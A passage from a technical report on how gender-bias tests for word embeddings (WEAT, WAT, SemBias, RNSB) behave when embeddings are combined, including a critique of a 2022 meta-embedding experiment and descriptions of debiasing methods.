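| nurse | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| librarian | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Difference between group means | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Spread | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.200 |
| Effect size | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2.00 |

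The raw difference stays at 0.4, yet the effect size rises to its maximum. Someone who saw only the last row would report amplification relative to both the average source and the most biased source. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of words, the effect sizes are 1.55, 1.55 and 1.73.)

How much of this to expect depends on how far real sources agree. Suppose that every source has an effect size of 1.2, with the same raw difference and the same spread. The table shows the effect size of their concatenation for different correlations between the sources' scores within each target group:

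| Correlation within groups | Two sources | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 1.46 | 1.66 |

The row for 0.8 corresponds to an overall correlation of 0.87, close to the 0.88 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found between GloVe and word2vec for occupation words. If the WEAT lists behave similarly, the rise from this cause alone would be about 0.04 to 0.06. The rise would grow with the number of sources, so bias scores would climb steadily in a study that adds sources one at a time, even if the raw association did not increase.

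The effect size of a concatenation can fall below the plain mean of its sources, because the guarantee applies to the weighted mean. Suppose source A has an effect size of 1.8 and a spread of 0.1, and source B has an effect size of 0.6 and a spread of 0.3, so both raw differences are 0.18. If the variation within groups is unrelated between the sources, the concatenation has an effect size of 1.06, which is above the weighted mean of 0.90 but below the plain mean of 1.20. If the sources lean in opposite directions, their biases can also cancel, and a study that averages absolute effect sizes, as Kaneko and colleagues do, would then find a drop.

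Plain averaging of the vectors behaves the same way if the cross terms are negligible. Under the more elaborate combining methods, the effect size also depends on the spread.

Reporting the raw difference as well would expose this effect, but raw differences are hard to compare across embeddings. Schröder and colleagues show that the largest possible association score in an embedding depends on how far apart the male and female terms lie, so a score of 0.2 may be large in one embedding and modest in another. Dividing each score by that maximum puts it on a common scale from −1 to 1. For a concatenation of unit-length sources, the maximum is the root mean square of the source maxima, which is never less than their mean. A word's rescaled score therefore can't exceed its highest rescaled score in the sources, so this correction doesn't reintroduce the apparent amplification.

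### The Word Association Test

WAT uses people's word associations as its standard of comparison. In *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test*, Du, Wu and Lan (2019) started with a public dataset in which participants saw a cue word and wrote down the first words that came to mind. After cleaning, the dataset held about 3.7 million responses from nearly 84,000 people. Du and colleagues used it to build a network of 12,217 words, linking two words if someone had given one in response to the other and giving more weight to links that occurred more often.

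They then spread gender information through the network. Ten masculine words, such as "he" and "father", start with the values (1, 0), and their ten feminine counterparts with (0, 1). All other words start with (0, 0). At each step every word receives a share of its neighbours' values, and the starting words are partly reset. The values settle down, and a word's human gender score is its masculine value minus its feminine one. (The paper writes this as the logarithm of a ratio of exponentials, which comes to the same thing.)

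Researchers test an embedding by computing each word's association score with the same masculine and feminine words, then correlating these scores with the human scores. Du and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.38 for ordinary embeddings. A correlation of 0 would mean that the embedding's gender associations have no linear relation to people's.

Averaging can raise this correlation too. Here are four words with invented scores:

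| | Human score | Source A | Source B | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.4 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| librarian | −0.1 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| engineer | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| builder | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Correlation with human scores | | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

In source A, "librarian" scores as more female than "nurse", and in source B, "builder" scores as almost gender-neutral. These errors partly cancel in the concatenation, so its scores follow the human ones more closely than either source's scores do, although none exceeds the larger of the two source scores.

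When the two target groups are equally large, the WEAT effect size is exactly twice the correlation between the association scores and a label of +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The same inequality therefore holds for WAT. If both source correlations are positive, the concatenation's correlation is at least their spread-weighted mean. Neither test measures the absolute size of a bias, since halving every association score in an embedding would leave both results unchanged.

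A higher WAT score may also reflect a better model of human associations in general. Before testing embeddings, Du and colleagues removed a set of words that are gendered by definition. If words such as "king" and "queen" stay on the list, representing them correctly raises an embedding's score, even though this isn't stereotyping.

The human scores that WAT uses as its standard are reasonable but not neutral. For occupations, they correlate with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes at 0.66, against 0.57 for scores from word2vec vectors, and both correlate with United States census data at 0.58. But the word-association network behind the human scores also contains links that have little to do with how writers use words. "Building" leans male because people connect both buildings and men with "tall", and "son" links to "some" because the words sound alike. An embedding that lacks such links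 would score lower on WAT without being meaningfully less stereotyped.

### SemBias

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SemBias, a set of 440 multiple-choice items. Each item has four word pairs: a Definition pair, which differs in gender by definition ("waiter" and "waitress"); a Stereotype pair, which reflects a gender stereotype ("doctor" and "nurse"); and two None pairs, which have no gender relation ("dog" and "cat", "cup" and "lid"). The 440 items combine each of 20 Stereotype pairs with each of 22 Definition pairs.

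For each pair of words, the test subtracts the second word's vector from the first's and compares the result with "he" minus "she". *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) counts the pair with the highest cosine similarity as the embedding's answer. If the cosines are 0.40 for "waiter" and "waitress", 0.45 for "doctor" and "nurse", 0.10 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.05 for "cup" and "lid", the answer is "doctor" and "nurse", the Stereotype pair.

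Zhao and colleagues report the three categories separately. Kaneko and colleagues add Stereotype and None together and treat the total as a bias score, so choosing "cup" and "lid" counts as much as choosing "doctor" and "nurse". The first choice is plain error: the embedding has represented gender poorly, but not in a stereotyped way. Zhao and colleagues' own results show how much this matters. They compared ordinary GloVe vectors with vectors debiased by the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, on all 440 items and on a harder subset of 40:

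| Items | Vectors | Definition | Stereotype | None | Stereotype + None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 440 | GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% | 19.8% |
| All 440 | Debiased GloVe | 84.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| Subset of 40 | GloVe | 57.5% | 20% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Subset of 40 | Debiased GloVe | 25% | 27.5% | 47.5% | 75% |

On the subset, the combined score rises from 42.5% to 75%, and 25 of the 32.5 points come from None. The debiased vectors do about as well as random guessing, which would give 25%, 25% and 50%. An embedding with no gender information would therefore count as very biased on this measure.

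It is unclear which items Kaneko and colleagues used. They say they report results on the subset, where each item is worth 2.5 percentage points. But their score for one fastText source is 13.2%, which is not a multiple of 2.5 and would match 58 of the full 440 items.

Combining sources can raise or lower a SemBias score, because the test counts only which pair ranks first, not how high its cosine is. Suppose the cosines for the Definition pair, the Stereotype pair and the higher-scoring None pair are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.45 in source A, and 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05 in source B. Source A gives the answer None and source B gives Definition. If the difference vectors are equally long, concatenation averages the cosines to 0.325, 0.40 and 0.25, so the answer becomes Stereotype, which neither source gives. With some other cosines, errors in both sources would cancel and leave the Definition pair ranked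 first. A lower combined score could therefore mean fewer stereotypes or just fewer mistakes, and only separate figures for Stereotype and None answers would show which.

### Relative Negative Sentiment Bias

WEAT compares two groups at a time. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, wanted a measure that covers many groups at once and has a closer connection to discrimination by software. They first train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from a word's vector whether the word is negative, using an existing list of positive and negative words. They then apply the classifier to terms for nationalities or religions, which ought to be neutral. Each term gets a probability of being negative, and dividing by the total turns these into shares that sum to 1. RNSB is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the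 shares from an equal distribution:

RNSB = Σ pᵢ ln(t pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of term i and t is the number of terms. It is 0 when all terms have the same probability.

If the classifier gives three nationalities probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, these sum to 1, so they are also the shares, and RNSB is 0.15. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 produce the same shares and the same RNSB, so RNSB measures only how unequally the classifier treats the terms. It doesn't show which group the classifier rates most negatively. Sweeney and Najafian found an RNSB of 0.62 for GloVe and 0.19 for word2vec on nationalities, and 0.37 and 0.10 on religions.

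The effect of combining sources depends on how the new classifier uses them. Suppose that source A gives the three nationalities probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and source B gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier that averaged these would produce 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and RNSB would fall from 0.15 to 0.04. Biases tend to cancel in this way when the sources associate different groups with negative sentiment.

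Agreement between the sources can have the opposite effect. If both give 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a classifier that treated them as independent evidence would add up their log-odds. The probabilities would move further from 0.5, to 0.69, 0.06 and 0.06, and RNSB would rise to 0.58. The actual change would probably be smaller, because real sources are far from independent and the penalty on large coefficients restrains the classifier. Still, RNSB can rise because the classifier detects sentiment better and with more certainty.

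### Whether a more consistent bias does more harm

A bias that applies reliably to every stereotyped word may do more harm than one of the same average size that varies from word to word, so a rise in the WEAT effect size under concatenation may not be just a statistical artefact that can be ignored.

Averaging can raise the effect size without changing the raw difference. For example, one source might score "engineer" at 0.5, "programmer" at −0.1, "nurse" at 0.1 and "librarian" at −0.5, while a second scores the same words at −0.1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1. Concatenating the sources averages these scores, which gives 0.2 for "engineer" and "programmer" and −0.2 for "nurse" and "librarian". The raw difference between the two pairs is 0.4 in each source and in the concatenation, but the effect size rises from 1.11 in each source to 2.00 in the concatenation.

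Suppose a program ranks occupations by their association with male terms. With either source embedding alone, one of the four comparisons between a male-stereotyped and a female-stereotyped job goes against the stereotype, but with the concatenation, all four follow it. The concatenation's higher effect size therefore reflects a real change in this program's rankings.

A different program might go wrong only when a score is above 0.3 or below −0.3, for example because other evidence usually outweighs a small gender association. Each source would then cause errors on two of the four words, and the concatenation on none. Averaging makes the bias consistent but also removes its extremes. Whether that helps or hurts depends on how the software uses the vectors, so it can't be determined from the effect size or the raw difference alone.

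### Ethayarajh and colleagues' criticism of WEAT

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, for two reasons.

Word frequency can distort the scores. In word2vec and GloVe, the square of a vector's length grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose a neutral word of length 1 has a dot product of 2 with both "he" and "she", but "he" has length 5 and "she" has length 4. The cosines are 0.4 and 0.5, so the word appears to lean female only because "he" is more common. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the problem often goes unnoticed for gender, since words such as "man" and "woman" occur about equally often. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words are not balanced in this way. Combining sources would reduce the error if it pointed in different directions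 in different sources, but the error would remain if the same words were more frequent in all the training texts.

Their other objection is to dividing by the spread. If each target group has only one word, the spread is exactly half the difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. In one of their tests, which compared "dog" with "cat", the raw difference was 0.001 and the effect size was 2.0. Changing the attribute words from "masculine" and "feminine" to "woman" and "man" also reversed a result, with "door" going from more male than "curtain" to more female. The standard gender tests use eight words per group, so their results are less extreme, but the "dog" and "cat" test shows that an effect size near 2 need not mean a strong association.

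WEAT can also miss a bias. In an example from *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), "secretary" and "engineer" have the same relative similarity to "he" and "she", so WEAT reports no bias even if both words lean towards the same gender. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but can't rule one out.

Ethayarajh and colleagues instead propose the relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the dot product of the word's unscaled vector and the gender direction scaled to length 1. For word2vec, under idealised conditions, RIPA is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the word's probability near one gendered word to its probability near the other. This lets researchers compare the embedding with its training text.

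Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the strength of gender associations in Wikipedia text with their strength in word2vec vectors trained on it. For 68 gender-stereotyped words, the average strength was 0.25 in the text and 0.45 in the vectors. For "nurse" it grew from 0.19 to 1.05 in the female direction. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words it hardly changed (0.125 against 0.119). They attribute the growth to indirect similarity, meaning that two words that rarely occur together still end up close if they share many neighbours. This amplification relative to the training text arises in a single embedding, before it is combined with any others.

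RIPA depends on the length of the vectors, so it needs care when applied to meta-embeddings. If two sources give a word the same RIPA and the words in each gendered pair are equally far apart in both sources, concatenating the sources multiplies the word's RIPA by √2, an apparent increase of 41%. Averaging them, if their spaces don't overlap, divides it by √2, an apparent decrease of 29%. Yet the words have the same relative positions in both meta-embeddings. A comparison would first have to put all the embeddings on a common scale, and RIPA's link to word probabilities wouldn't automatically carry over to the combined vectors.

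### Bias in clusters and classifiers

As researchers usually apply them to gender, WEAT, WAT and SemBias all compare words with explicitly gendered terms. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, show how much bias these comparisons can miss. They examined word2vec vectors debiased by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, which removes each neutral word's component along the gender direction, and GloVe vectors that Zhao and colleagues trained to keep gender in a single dimension.

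The first experiment used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors of the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words, as measured in the original vectors, into two clusters without any information about gender. The second trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Vectors | Clusters that match gender bias | Classifier accuracy |
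|---|---|---|
| word2vec, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| word2vec, debiased | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe, original | 100% | 98.65% |
| GloVe, gender-neutral training | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Debiasing had moved "nurse" away from the explicitly female words but left it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg therefore suggest another measure, the percentage of male-biased or female-biased words among a word's nearest neighbours. In the word2vec vectors, this percentage had a correlation of 0.74 with the words' original bias before debiasing and still 0.69 afterwards.

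They argue that discrimination is more likely to arise from these indirect links than from the similarity of "nurse" to "she". A program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to reject applicants whose résumés contain one female-stereotyped word, then reject those whose résumés contain other such words, without processing a pronoun. Du and colleagues' results clearly show the gap between the tests. The same debiasing method reduced the WAT correlation of their own word2vec vectors from 0.35 to 0.05, which by itself would suggest that almost no bias was left.

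A meta-embedding can therefore have low scores on the first three tests and still have high recoverability. Measuring recoverability requires deciding where the labels come from. Gonen and Goldberg took them from the original embedding, so their classifier had to recover that embedding's gender associations. A meta-embedding combines several original embeddings, and labels taken from one of them would favour any combination in which that embedding has a large share. Labels based on human ratings avoid this problem.

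The choice of words limits what all of these tests can detect. Swinger and colleagues point out that an expert in the United States might never think of testing for caste bias against certain Indian surnames. Their algorithm instead sorts names and ordinary words into clusters and searches for unusually strong links between them. In three public embeddings, it found racial, religious and age biases as well as gender biases. A study that uses only the standard gender word lists can't show how combining embeddings affects the other biases.

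### The shape of the vector space

Recent work questions WEAT's use of cosine similarity. Cosines are easiest to interpret when the vectors vary about equally in all directions, but in many embeddings a few directions dominate. Two unrelated words can then look similar just because both have large values in those directions. As *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) also cautions, a WEAT effect size may therefore be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed.

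Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) tried to correct for this in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. They estimated the mean and covariance of each model's vectors from 100,000 samples, subtracted the mean, and rescaled the space so that every direction had the same variance, a procedure called whitening. They chose the whitening method that changes the original vectors least. In their GloVe vectors, the average cosine between random words was 0.19 before whitening and close to zero afterwards. In GPT-2, an early language model, the average was 0.997 before whitening.

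They then ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models. More than 30% of the 70 results changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse, and effect sizes rose in some tests and fell in others. Only two of the seven models, GloVe and word2vec, are word embeddings in the sense used here, so the 30% figure doesn't show how often results would change for those two. Whitening also improved agreement with human similarity ratings mainly in the models with the most uneven spaces, so the case for whitening GloVe and word2vec is weaker.

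Methods for combining embeddings also change the shape of the space. Dimension weights stretch it by design, and Kaneko and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may make it more even. A difference in effect size between a meta-embedding and its sources can therefore come from a change in the bias, a smaller spread of scores, or a change in geometry that affects biased and unbiased words alike.

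## The 2022 experiment on gender bias in meta-embeddings

Kaneko and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether combining word embeddings amplifies their biases, and it appears to be the only one so far. They published the study in December 2022 in the *Findings of EMNLP*, a publication of a large language-processing conference. They reported that combining embeddings amplifies gender bias and concluded that using more sources amplifies it more.

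Their scores support the first claim when compared with the average source, but mostly not when compared with the most biased source. Part of the increase could also come from averaging out the sources' disagreements rather than from stronger underlying associations. The paper also tests ways of removing bias, but the results below are for untreated embeddings. The comparisons with the most biased source and the calculations about averaging are this report's own.

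### Sources, methods and tests

The experiment used four published embeddings, each with 300 numbers per word: word2vec vectors trained on Google News, GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, and two sets of fastText vectors, one trained on Common Crawl and the other on Wikipedia and other text. Kaneko and colleagues combined them by concatenation, averaging, global linear projection, the locally linear method and the averaged autoencoder.

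The experiment measured gender bias with WEAT, WAT and SemBias. A higher score on any of them counts as more bias. The WEAT score is the mean effect size of three tests. The first compares how strongly male and female names are associated with career and family words. The other two make the same comparison for male and female terms, one with mathematics and arts words and the other with science and arts words.

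They also measured accuracy, which matters because vectors that had lost most of their meaning could score low on WEAT and WAT. They used two word-pair benchmarks, SimLex and MEN, and a test of how well a system labels parts of speech using the vectors.

### Scores with all four sources

These are the bias scores of three of the combining methods, next to the average score of the sources:

| | WEAT | WAT | SemBias |
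|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four sources | 1.22 | 0.52 | 15.6% |
| Averaging | 1.46 | 0.53 | 18.0% |
| Locally linear method | 1.39 | 0.56 | 30.0% |
| Autoencoder | 1.28 | 0.53 | 11.1% |

Concatenation scored above the mean of the source embeddings on WEAT (1.33), WAT and SemBias. Global projection scored above the mean on WEAT and SemBias and equalled it on WAT, at 0.52.

The size of the increase varies a lot. On WEAT, averaging scores 20% above the source mean and the autoencoder 5% above. On WAT, both are only 0.01 above it. The paper rounds to two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.02. On SemBias, the locally linear method scores nearly double the source mean, while the autoencoder scores well below it.

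The autoencoder's low SemBias score doesn't seem to reflect a general loss of meaning. It scored 43.7 on SimLex, 81.1 on MEN and 89.1 on part-of-speech labelling, compared with reported source means of 44.1, 80.1 and 88.8. The 88.8 looks wrong, though, because the four sources' listed part-of-speech scores average 86.9, which would make the autoencoder's gain 2.2 points instead of 0.3.

### Scores with two and three sources

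To see whether the number of sources matters, Kaneko and colleagues also combined two and three sources at a time and averaged the results for each number. Four sources form six pairs and four triples. If the experiment covered all of them, each source appeared equally often for any given number of sources, so a change in the average scores as the number grows can't come from adding a particularly biased source late.

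Two of the series show how much the pattern depends on the method and the test:

| | Mean single source | Two sources | Three sources | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, WEAT | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Global projection, WAT | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Kaneko and colleagues write that bias tends to grow "in proportion to the number of source embeddings". Concatenation fits that description well on WEAT, where the score rises by 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03 as sources are added. They name the autoencoder on SemBias as the only case in which bias does not rise, but global projection on WAT is another, since its score falls with two sources and returns to the starting level only with four.

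### The average source and the most biased source

The four-source combinations have 15 scores, one for each of the five methods on each of the three tests. Thirteen are higher than the mean score of the sources. The exceptions are the autoencoder on SemBias and global projection on WAT.

A developer who picks a source at random can expect less measured bias than from most of these combinations. But only five of the 15 scores for combinations are higher than the score of the most biased source on the same test, and none of the five is on WAT.

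The 13 higher scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because all five methods used the same four sources and the same word lists, so the scores are not independent. Some increase on WEAT and WAT was to be expected, because a concatenation normally scores somewhat higher on these tests than its sources do on average, even if no word's association has become stronger.

The experiment gives much stronger evidence that meta-embeddings inherit bias from their sources. On WEAT and WAT, no meta-embedding method using all four sources produced a bias score below the sources' average, so combining embeddings did not remove the gender associations that the sources share.

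### What the individual WEAT tests show

An earlier paper shows what lies behind the WEAT averages. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, tested word2vec and GloVe vectors from the same training texts and reported each test separately. The means of the three WEAT tests match the 2022 scores for these two sources:

| | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
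| WEAT, names with career and family | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| WEAT, science and arts | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| Mean of the three | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| WAT | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| SemBias, all 440 items | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| SemBias, subset of 40 items | 50.0% | 32.5% |

Word2vec and GloVe both score close to the maximum of 2 on the names test, so it could add at most 0.03 to the word2vec mean and 0.05 to the GloVe mean. A fastText embedding in the same paper scored 1.65 on it, which leaves a little more room. Most of the rise from 1.22 to 1.46 under averaging therefore probably came from the mathematics and science tests. The three-test mean doesn't show this, or how much the source embeddings differ. Word2vec's effect size for mathematics is twice GloVe's.

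The smaller increases leave the meta-embeddings close to word2vec's own WEAT score of 1.31. The autoencoder, at 1.28, is less biased than word2vec on this test, and concatenation, at 1.33, is slightly more biased.

### Whether averaging out disagreements could explain the rise

When the sources' disagreements average out, the scores vary less. How much of the rise under concatenation could come from this smoothing alone?

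Suppose that all sources have the same effect size, d₁, the same raw difference and the same spread, and that the association scores of any two sources have a correlation of ρ across the target words. Concatenating N of them at unit length gives an effect size of

d_N = d₁ / √([1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N)

With d₁ = 1.22, the formula gives these series:

| | One source | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
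| ρ = 0.77 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| ρ = 0.79 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| ρ = 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Reported for concatenation | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

A realistic correlation of 0.79 reproduces the reported total increase. The table's other two values are the correlations that Rozado (0.77) and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (0.88) found between embeddings, though neither used the WEAT lists. At 0.88, smoothing would account for about half of the increase.

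So smoothing alone could have produced the rise under concatenation, but this doesn't show that it did. The value of 0.79 was chosen to match the last figure, so only the two middle figures test the formula, and it overestimates them by 0.03 and 0.02. It predicts a large first step and then smaller ones, while the reported scores climb almost evenly.

A different explanation, that one source has much longer vectors than the others, would give even steps. That source would dominate every concatenation that includes it, and it would be in a quarter of the single embeddings, half of the pairs, three quarters of the triples and the full set of four. Suppose it were word2vec, which scored 1.31, and that every combination without word2vec scored 1.19, the average of the other three sources. The average scores would then be 1.22, 1.25, 1.28 and 1.31, and a little smoothing would close the remaining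 gap. In that case the meta-embedding would mostly reproduce one of its more biased sources. The experiment doesn't show that word2vec dominates in this way, but repeating the concatenation with all vectors scaled to length 1 would rule out this explanation.

The smoothing formula does worse on other results. Averaging the vectors gave 1.46 on WEAT, which the formula would produce only if the correlation between sources were about 0.60, lower than the correlations above. If the four vector spaces were unrelated, so that the cross terms between them vanished, averaging and concatenation would give identical cosines whatever the lengths of the vectors. The gap between 1.46 for averaging and 1.33 for concatenation therefore suggests that the cross terms did not vanish for the words in these tests, unless the software prepared the vectors differently for the two methods.

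On WAT, the formula with a correlation of 0.79 predicts a rise from 0.52 to 0.57, but averaging reached only 0.53. The correlation may well differ between the WAT and WEAT words, but the assumptions of equal sources and simple smoothing clearly don't fit the whole experiment.

Bias researchers also use averaging deliberately to get more consistent scores. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings for each pairing of a method and a text, changing only the random seed. They averaged the bias scores to remove the influence of the seeds before comparing ways of scoring bias. Most words already had fairly consistent scores across seeds, so much of the disagreement among the four sources in the 2022 experiment probably comes from their different texts and methods. Calling that disagreement "noise" is a simplification,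 since it may reflect a real difference between news articles and web pages.

Raw differences between the group means would help to separate these explanations, since smoothing leaves them unchanged.

### Missing error bars

Kaneko and colleagues give no error bars or significance tests for the differences between combinations and sources. This matters most for WEAT, which uses only 16 target words per test. If one treats those words as a random sample, an effect size of 1.22 has a standard error of roughly 0.3, and the mean of three independent tests has one of about 0.2. The increases over the source mean listed above range from 0.06 to 0.24.

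The comparison is more precise than those figures suggest, because the sources and the combinations are tested on the same words, so much of the error cancels. Measuring how much cancels would require resampling the words many times and recomputing all the scores each time. Sampling error is less of a problem for WAT. If it used all 12,217 words in the association network, the standard error of each correlation would be below 0.01.

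The word vectors are also uncertain. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) introduces GloVe-V, a method that estimates how precisely the training text determines each GloVe vector. It holds the vectors of the context words fixed and treats each word's vector as the result of a regression on its co-occurrence counts, so rare words get wider margins of error. Researchers can then sample many plausible versions of the vectors and recompute the bias score for each version.

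Vallebueno and colleagues applied GloVe-V to the same three gender tests, using vectors trained on twentieth-century American texts. The names test had the largest effect size, significantly larger than that of the mathematics test (p < 0.001) but not that of the science test (p = 0.11). The four sources in the 2022 experiment were trained on far more text, so this kind of error should be smaller for them. GloVe-V couldn't have supplied all the missing error bars, because it works only for GloVe and needs the original co-occurrence counts.

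*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) also argues against expressing bias as a single number, and the intervals it calculates are fairly wide.

The scores of global projection and the autoencoder also depend on their random starting values. The autoencoder's WEAT score is only 0.06 above the source mean, and without repeated runs one can't tell whether that gap would persist.

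### Problems with the tests and the text

Kaneko and colleagues used the WEAT names test as development data to choose settings, and also included it in the reported scores. The reported word2vec mean is 1.31, which matches an average that includes this test; without it, the mean would be about 1.0. Choosing settings on a test can raise or lower the score on that test, depending on what the researchers were aiming for. Plain concatenation and averaging have no settings to choose, so their scores should be unaffected.

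The SemBias scores of the combinations, like fastText's 13.2%, fit the full set of 440 items rather than the subset of 40 that the paper describes. Averaging's 18.0% corresponds to 79 of 440 items, and the autoencoder's 11.1% to 49. The scores for word2vec and GloVe also match those Kaneko and Bollegala reported for the full set. The choice of items makes a big difference, since these two embeddings tie on the full set but are 17.5 points apart on the subset.

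If the scores do refer to 440 items, averaging exceeds the most biased source by four items, 79 against 75. The items are also not independent, since each stereotype pair appears in 22 of them and each definition pair in 20. A change in the vectors for one definition pair could move the score by 4.5 points, which equals the difference between the autoencoder and the source mean.

The locally linear method's 30.0% is too high to dismiss in this way, as it amounts to about 63 more items than the source mean. But the method is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, not the differences between word vectors that SemBias depends on. It may have made more stereotyped choices or more mistakes, and the combined score doesn't separate the two.

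Some of the paper's statements about GloVe and the locally linear method also disagree with its results table. In the table, GloVe is the most biased source on WAT, but it ties with word2vec on SemBias and scores lower than word2vec on WEAT. The locally linear method scores lower than averaging on WEAT and higher on WAT and SemBias.

The experiment covers only gender bias in English, and its tests treat gender as either male or female. Kaneko and colleagues chose gender because there were several debiasing methods and test datasets to compare. They did not directly test racial, religious or age bias, where the source embeddings agree less and combining them might have a different effect.

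### Later work

No replication or detailed critique of these results seems to have appeared by December 2026. Later papers cite the finding or study related questions.

*Together We Make Sense* (2023), co-written by Bollegala, combines sense embeddings, which give a word a separate vector for each of its meanings. Its ethics section cites the 2022 experiment as evidence that combining word embeddings can amplify "social biases", though the experiment measured only gender bias. It recommends testing the new combined embeddings for bias before deployment, but reports no new measurement of amplification.

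*Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) studies bias reduction in the word embeddings word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet Numberbatch. It merges the vectors of two words from one embedding to represent people who belong to two social groups at once. It doesn't merge vectors for the same word from several embeddings, so it can't confirm or contradict the 2022 result.

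## Removing bias before or after combining

Someone building a meta-embedding can debias the sources before combining them, debias the result afterwards, or do both. Kaneko and colleagues tested all three options with the same four sources, five combining methods and three bias tests they had used without debiasing. Each option lowered the average bias scores, but combining sources that were already debiased mostly raised the scores again.

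The experiment used three published debiasing methods, each of which removes something different. Kaneko and colleagues supplied the proof about concatenation and averaging. The worked examples and further calculations are original to this report.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced hard debiasing together with the gender direction. The method first neutralises every word that ought to have no gender, such as "nurse", by subtracting the word's component along the gender direction and rescaling what remains to length 1:

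w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

where g is the gender direction, also of length 1. Suppose g is the first of three dimensions and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Subtracting the gender component leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), and rescaling gives (0, 0.8, 0.6).

The method then equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It replaces the parts of the two vectors that lie outside the gender direction g with their average, and gives the two words equal and opposite components along g. The pair now differs only along g, and neutralised words such as "babysit" have no component in that direction, so they are equally similar to both words. Equalising also removes some useful differences, such as the use of "grandfather" but not "grandmother" as a verb for exempting something from a new regulation.

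The guarantee covers only comparisons between neutralised words and equalised pairs. It doesn't cover comparisons with first names outside those pairs, which the first of the three WEAT tests uses. It also doesn't cover the similarity between two neutralised words, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", which is why Gonen and Goldberg found that clusters of hard-debiased words still matched gender. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) repeated the clustering test on four Dutch embeddings. In three of them, the clusters matched gender almost perfectly before and after hard debiasing. In the fourth, the accuracy fell only from 0.611 to 0.605.

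### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative null-space projection, works as follows:

1. Label a set of words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
3. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier uses. This projects the vectors onto the classifier's null-space, where it gives the same output for every word.
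4. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Unlike hard debiasing, this changes all words, including "he" and "she", and it doesn't rescale the vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of the method on GloVe, labelling words as male-biased or female-biased by their position between "he" and "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before the rounds and 49.3% afterwards. Its accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, but 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs such as "mother" and "father", so much of the gender information lies in directions that people wouldn't think to list.

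Nonlinear gender information remained after the 35 rounds: a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. Neighbourhoods also changed little, with the correlation between an occupation's original bias and the share of originally biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours falling from 0.852 to 0.734.

Many rounds of projection may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as many, and attributes the other effects of the extra rounds to the loss of dimensions. A lower bias score after 35 rounds could therefore be partly due to this loss of dimensions.

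### Dictionary-based debiasing

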